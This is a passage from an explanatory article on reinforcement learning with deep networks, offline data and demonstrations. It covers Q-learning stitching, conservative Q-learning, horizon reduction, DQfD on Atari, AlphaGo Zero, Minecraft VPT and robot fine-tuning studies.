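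They also chose a different learning problem, contrastive reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a goal, such as a place to reach, but no demonstrations or rewards. Its network learns to pick out, from a batch of candidates, the situation that came later in the same episode. The policy then learns to choose actions that make the goal a likely future according to the network. Depth may help partly because the correct answer comes from what happened rather than from the network's own estimate. Wang and colleagues themselves point to the use of classification, which is also how language models are trained.

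Scores in the table are the average number of steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spent near its goal.

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm pushing an object (easy version) | 308 | 762 |
| Four-legged robot, hardest maze | 215 | 387 |
| Four-legged robot, big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid robot | 12.6 | 649 |
| Humanoid robot, U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 |

Some gains are 50-fold or more, but the largest ratios come from tasks where the shallow network almost never reached the goal. Performance often jumped at a particular depth, such as 8 layers in the big maze and 64 in the U-shaped one. The humanoid threw itself towards the goal with 4 layers and walked with 16. An agent with 256 layers learned to vault over the wall in the U-shaped maze. Performance in that maze was still rising at 1,024 layers, but training at that depth took 134 hours instead of 3.

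Adding layers also increased capacity with fewer parameters than widening them. In all three tasks where Wang and colleagues compared the two, a network with 8 layers of 256 units beat one with 4 layers of 2,048 units. The wide network had about 35 million parameters, while even a 32-layer network with 256 units per layer has about 2 million.

The remedies did not make depth useful everywhere. Standard value-based methods gained nothing beyond 4 layers, and extra depth did not help in a test of behaviour cloning on expert recordings. Extra depth failed mainly in value-based methods, since Hilton and colleagues had already found that their law held, with more noise, when they deepened actor-critic networks.

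Later work suggests that such deep networks are not the only solution. *ANCRe* (2026) repeated the experiment with 16 and 64 layers and found that standard residual networks underuse the extra depth. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) had the network evaluate sequences of three actions, much like the chunks used in robot imitation. In the hardest four-legged maze, a 2-layer network trained this way did about as well as a 16-layer one that evaluated single actions. On the humanoid task, action sequences kept their advantage as the networks got deeper.

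A deeper network might do better because it learns more from the same experience, or because it plays better and so collects better experience. Wang and colleagues separated these effects by training three networks at once. One network, the collector, played and stored its experience, and the other two, one deep and one shallow, learned only from that experience. With a 32-layer collector, the deep learner did far better than the shallow one in all three tasks. With a 4-layer collector, which explored little, both learners did about equally badly, so the deep network's extra capacity could not make up for situations missing from its data.

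## Reinforcement learning on recorded data and after imitation

Offline reinforcement learning is also limited by situations missing from its recordings, because the agent cannot collect more data. However, the recorded rewards can in principle let it outperform whoever made the recordings. An agent can also surpass its demonstrators by first cloning their behaviour and then practising.

### Joining the good parts of different recordings

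Many offline methods build on Q-learning, a value-based method. Its training works like the temporal-difference updates described earlier, except that the target uses the highest estimate for any action in the next situation, whatever the current policy would do there:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} \bar{Q}(s', a')$$

After training, the agent plays the action with the highest estimate.

Reinforcement learning on recorded data can join parts of different recordings, which researchers call stitching. Suppose two NetHack players reach similar staircases. One has 100 points and dies at once, while the other has 10 points and goes on to earn 500 more. Ignoring the discount, the best action at the staircase is worth 500, and the update passes that value back to the moves that took the first player there. The agent learns the first player's opening and the second player's continuation, which together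 earn 600 points. The players scored 100 and 510, and a clone that could not tell them apart would average 305. Stitching works only if the network treats the two staircases as similar.

### Actions missing from the recordings

The Q-learning update uses the highest estimated value among all actions, so it needs estimates even for actions nobody took. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik et al., 2017) explains that the data contains nothing to keep the estimates for those actions realistic, and that training spreads the highest of them through the whole network.

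Suppose 90 of NetHack's 93 actions never appear in a certain kind of position. Each is worth 10 points, but the network's estimates are typically off by 2. The highest of the 90 estimates will be about 15, so the target is about 5 points too high, and the targets for earlier steps that depend on it are too high as well. An agent that could play would try the overrated action, earn 10 points and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't try it.

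A common remedy, conservative Q-learning, adds a penalty to the usual training error:

$$\alpha\Big(\log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')} - Q(s,a)\Big)$$

The penalty lowers the estimates for all actions and raises the estimate for the recorded one, with $\alpha$ setting its strength. With four actions, each estimated at 1, the bracket is 1.39. If the estimate for an unrecorded action rises to 3, the bracket rises to 2.34. The bracket is the cross-entropy loss of behaviour cloning, with the value estimates used as unnormalised log probabilities. Conservative Q-learning therefore adds a behaviour cloning loss to the Q-learning loss.

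Varied recordings reduce the need for this caution. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025), a survey, describes ExORL, a project in which agents collected diverse data by exploring without any reward. The survey reports that ordinary reinforcement learning methods beat specialised offline ones on those recordings. When players choose differently in the same position, cloning becomes harder, but value learning has more actions to compare. However, human players vary their actions much less than an agent built to explore.

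### One network for forty Atari games

*Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (Kumar et al., 2022) describes training a single network on recordings of 40 Atari games. The recordings came from agents that learned each game by trial and error, so they range from poor early play to much better late play. One dataset holds the first fifth of each learning run, and the other holds the whole run. The table gives scores as a percentage of a human player's, averaged over the middle half of the games. The decision transformer is a kind of clone that receives a target return as an input, much as some chess networks receive a rating.

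| Recordings | Steps | Average score in the recordings | Offline Q-learning | Decision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fifth of each run | 400 million | 51% | 77.8% | 30.6% |
| Whole run | 2 billion | 93.5% | 114.1% | 111.8% |

On the weaker recordings, Q-learning beat the average recorded score by about 50%, while the decision transformer fell well below it. On the better recordings, the two methods scored nearly the same, although the Q-learning network had 80 million parameters and the transformer had 200 million. Rewards therefore helped most when the demonstrations were mediocre.

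The 77.8% is weaker evidence for stitching than it looks, because the 51% average includes the agents' earliest attempts, and a clone of only their best games might also beat that average. The table does not isolate the effect of dataset size either, since the larger dataset also contains better play.

The results on network size are clearer. Kumar and colleagues changed the network's design, rescaled its internal features to a fixed length, and had it predict probabilities for a range of possible returns instead of a single number. With these changes, performance rose with network size, roughly as a power law. Predicting probabilities raised the median score from 41.1% to 53.5% for a network with 50 layers, and from 59.5% to 98.9% for one with 101. Most of these results come from one training run each.

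The pretrained network also adapted quickly to altered versions of three of its games. After 3 million frames of practice, it scored higher than an agent trained from scratch on the altered game for 50 million. It did not adapt well to an entirely new game, *Space Invaders*.

### A billion robot steps

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) varied the amount of data while keeping its source the same. Scripts controlled simulated robots that moved cubes, pressed buttons or wandered through a maze at random, and recorded between 1 million and 1 billion steps for each task. An agent trained on this data had to reach a requested goal, such as a particular arrangement of eight cubes. Every training run processed about 5 billion samples, regardless of how many were unique.

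One study compared behaviour cloning with three offline reinforcement learning methods. None of the methods solved all four tasks with a billion steps, and all failed completely with eight cubes. Their success rates often stopped rising far below 100%.

Neither inadequate recordings nor small networks explained the failure. On tasks with two cubes or a smaller button puzzle, the methods generally improved as data from the same scripts increased. Networks up to 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks, but the methods still failed with eight cubes. Longer training, larger batches and transformers did not solve the problem either.

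Park and colleagues blame the horizon, meaning the number of steps between an action and its result. Each Q-learning target depends on the estimate for the next step, so an error can travel back through the whole chain. They demonstrated this with a simulated combination lock, a row of states with one right action in each. A wrong action sends the agent back to the start, and the agent loses one point at every step until it reaches the end.

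The error matters most in the first state, where it is largest. A wrong action there wastes a single step, so the right action is worth only one point more. If the lock has 4,096 states and each link in the chain adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the error in the first state is about 41 points, enough to hide the one-point difference. In the experiment, estimates got worse with distance from the end, even though each agreed well with its neighbour. A larger network hardly helped.

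The remedy for the values is to add up $n$ recorded rewards before relying on an estimate:

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n \bar{Q}(s_{t+n}, a')$$

With $n = 64$, the chain in the example has 64 links instead of 4,096, and the error falls to 0.64. This change alone greatly improved the scaling curves on several robot tasks.

The policy also has a horizon problem, because the best next motion depends in a complicated way on a distant goal. It helps to split the policy into one network that proposes a subgoal a few dozen steps ahead and another that chooses the motions to reach it. On the eight-cube task, only methods with this split made any progress. They included plain behavioral cloning with a split policy, which uses no value estimates, so splitting the policy mattered more on this task than learning from rewards.

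Park and colleagues combined both remedies in a method called SHARSA. A cloned network proposes several subgoals, a value network picks the best, and another cloned network carries it out. The value network learns only how well the recorded behaviour went, so it never has to rate an action nobody took. A version of SHARSA was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, but it did not master them, and in some cases more data did not improve the result.

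Shorter chains have a drawback when the demonstrators are weak. The sum over $n$ recorded rewards includes the effect of any blunder within those $n$ steps, so the agent can combine parts of different recordings only where one $n$-step stretch ends and another begins. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that learning from fixed-length stretches can make a good policy and a bad one indistinguishable, even with unlimited data. Methods that use long stretches therefore suit recordings of competent demonstrators better than those of beginners.

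### Demonstrations as a head start

If the agent can play the game, it can test its own estimates. Hester and colleagues built a method for this case, Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD). It first trains only on recordings, with a loss that has four parts:

$$J = J_{1} + \lambda_1 J_n + \lambda_2 J_E + \lambda_3 J_{L2}$$

- $J_1$ is the ordinary Q-learning error.
- $J_n$ is the same error with ten recorded rewards added up first.
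- $J_E$ pushes the value of the demonstrator's action above all the others.
- $J_{L2}$ discourages large weights, which limits overfitting.

The weights $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ balance the parts. The third part is

$$J_E = \max_{a}\big[Q(s,a) + l(a_E, a)\big] - Q(s,a_E)$$

where $a_E$ is the demonstrator's action and $l$ is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. If the network rates the demonstrator's action at 5.0 and the next best at 4.6, the penalty is 4.6 + 0.8 − 5.0 = 0.4. It disappears once the gap is at least 0.8. Kurin and colleagues' *Atari Grand Challenge* agents used this offline loss without any practice.

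DQfD then starts to play. It stores its own experience alongside the demonstrations, never deletes the demonstrations, and trains more often on the steps it predicts worst. One person played 3 to 12 episodes of each of 42 Atari games, which gave 5,574 to 75,472 steps per game. DQfD scored higher over the first million steps than the same kind of agent without demonstrations in 41 of the 42 games. On average, the agent without demonstrations needed 83 million steps to catch up.

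This average hides large differences between games. The table shows the average scores of each agent in its best stretch of 3 million steps.

| Game | Best human episode | Cloning only | Practice only | DQfD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Private Eye* | 74,456 | 43,048 | 154 | 42,457 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 34,900 | 576 | 0.1 | 4,638 |
| *Hero* | 99,320 | 5,903 | 22,290 | 105,929 |
| *Road Runner* | 20,200 | 8,795 | 51,688 | 50,200 |
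| *Video Pinball* | 32,420 | 10,656 | 101,340 | 19,123 |

The agent without demonstrations finished with the higher score in 22 of the 42 games, though sometimes by a small margin. In *Road Runner*, which had the fewest demonstrations, DQfD led for 36 million steps before the other agent caught up. The demonstrations remained useful mainly in games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, where random play almost never earns a reward. In the hardest of these games, DQfD used the demonstrations more and more as training went on, perhaps because the agent kept reaching new screens that the demonstrator had already shown it how to handle.

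DQfD beat the best human episode in 14 games, and cloning alone did so in none. But each game had one demonstrator and one fixed set of recordings, so the experiment does not show how much more recorded play would have helped.

### Go with and without human games

The Go program AlphaGo also began with imitation. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a 13-layer network on 30 million positions from an online Go server. It predicted the human move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier programs. Even small improvements in accuracy made the program play much better. The network then improved by playing against itself.

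Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. According to DeepMind (2017), which built both programs, Zero started from random moves and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated a world champion. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that after 40 days of training, Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee, an earlier version. With that gap, AlphaGo Lee would be expected to win about one game in 4,100.

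The two programs also differed in design, so the gap does not measure how much the human games helped or hurt. Still, superhuman play did not require the 30 million expert positions. Go is unusually well suited to learning without demonstrations because every game has a winner, a computer can simulate the rules perfectly, and looking ahead finds better moves than the network's first choice. Those better moves then replace human moves as the network's training targets.

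### Minecraft and the problem of forgetting

Minecraft lacks these advantages. Collecting a single log takes 60 consecutive attack presses, so an agent that pressed attack at random half the time would succeed about once in $10^{18}$ attempts. For *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, OpenAI started with the network trained to imitate online players and rewarded it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, with ten minutes per episode. According to *Interpretability in Action* (2024), this training took more than 230,000 hours of game time, over three times the length of the video collection.

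| Starting point | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Random network | almost 0 |
| Clone of all 70,000 hours of video | about 13 |
| The same clone, trained further on early-game videos | 25 |

The best agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in about 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. The rates for human players with the same goal were 57%, 15% and 12%.

The early-game videos were already in the 70,000 hours, so the additional gain came from giving them more weight, not from new recordings. The general clone learned to mine iron ore and make furnaces but never to smelt the ore, probably because it tried smelting too rarely to discover the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that players consistently make tables and simple tools in their first few minutes, so a clone trained on those minutes crafts much more readily.

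Reinforcement learning can also erase skills the agent learned by imitation. While the agent learns to chop trees, it gets no reward for the later skills, and the changes to its weights can overwrite them. So OpenAI added a penalty for moving away from the original clone's action probabilities. Without this penalty, progress stopped after 100,000 episodes, and the agent never got beyond simple wooden items.

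*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) also found forgetting in NetHack, starting from a network that Tuyls and colleagues had cloned from AutoAscend. The agent spends most of its practice on the early levels, so its new experience does not preserve what it learned about deeper ones. To retain those skills, the researchers reused some of the AutoAscend recordings during practice. They also trained the part of the network that predicts future reward for 500 million steps before letting the rest change. In Tuyls and colleagues' comparison, the agent that was cloned and then practised outscored the best clone but not AutoAscend.

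### What an extra demonstration adds to an agent that practises

Recent robot experiments come closest to measuring how much extra demonstrations help when reinforcement learning follows imitation. *VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports an average success rate in simulated tasks of 0.70 for a model cloned from 10 demonstrations per task and 0.89 for one cloned from 100. A model cloned from 10 demonstrations and then trained further with reinforcement learning reached 0.93. The 90 extra demonstrations improved the cloned model by 19 percentage points, but they could improve the model with further training by at most 7. The experiment did not include reinforcement learning after 100 demonstrations, so the actual gain is unknown.

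Xu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertGen*, used simple scripts to record 50, 200, 500 or 1,000 demonstrations of four simulated tasks. They trained a policy to imitate the demonstrations, then trained it further with reinforcement learning, rewarding only success. Results were much the same with 200 or more demonstrations, but the average success rate fell to 58.2% with 50. Reinforcement learning without any demonstrations failed almost completely.

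Practice worked even when the demonstrations were poor. Across eight tasks, the scripts that provided the demonstrations succeeded between 9% and 66% of the time, and the policies succeeded between 52% and almost 100% of the time after practice. On the task of putting an object into a closed drawer, the clone's success rate rose from 0.5% before practice to 80.7% after it.

Variety still mattered, partly because this method leaves the cloned network unchanged and learns only which random noise to feed it. The robot can therefore make only motions the clone can produce. When every demonstration of lifting a banana started with the banana on the left half of the table, success after practice fell by 23 points. On a stacking task where the scripts had led to 67% success, Xu and colleagues replaced them with six human demonstrations, which a program expanded into 1,000 variations, and the result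 was substantially better.

A theoretical result in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) explains why more demonstrations might stop helping after a certain point. If a demonstrator takes a crucial action 10% of the time in some situation, there is a 35% chance that the action is absent from ten recorded visits to that situation, and a 0.5% chance that it is absent from 50. A clone that exactly matches the recordings gives a missing action zero probability, so reinforcement learning that starts from the clone's choices never tries it, however long training lasts. Once the data contain all the useful actions, reinforcement learning can find the best ones, and more recordings add little.

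To fix this, Wagenmaker and colleagues train the clone to allow for its own uncertainty. Suppose a situation has four possible actions and, before any data is seen, every mixture of them is equally likely. An action that never appears in ten recorded visits gets a probability of 1 in 14, and after 1,000 visits 1 in 1,004. In simulated and real robot tasks, training the clone this way made practice more effective without making the clone worse at the start. They also cite language-model studies in which a lower cross-entropy loss sometimes went with worse results after further training, because the model had become overconfident. The loss that scaling studies measure may therefore be a poor guide to how well a clone will learn from practice.

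This reasoning favours using recordings from a wide range of players. A beginner's mistakes directly lower a clone's score, but an agent can correct them through practice. A rare good move that only a few strong players make, however, has to be in the data for the agent to find it. The Minecraft agent's results are consistent with this, since it learned from videos from anyone who posted them and still outdid its human comparison group at finding diamonds. These studies did not vary the players' skill and the number of recordings separately, so they do not show how many beginners' games would be as useful as one expert's game to an agent that can practise.
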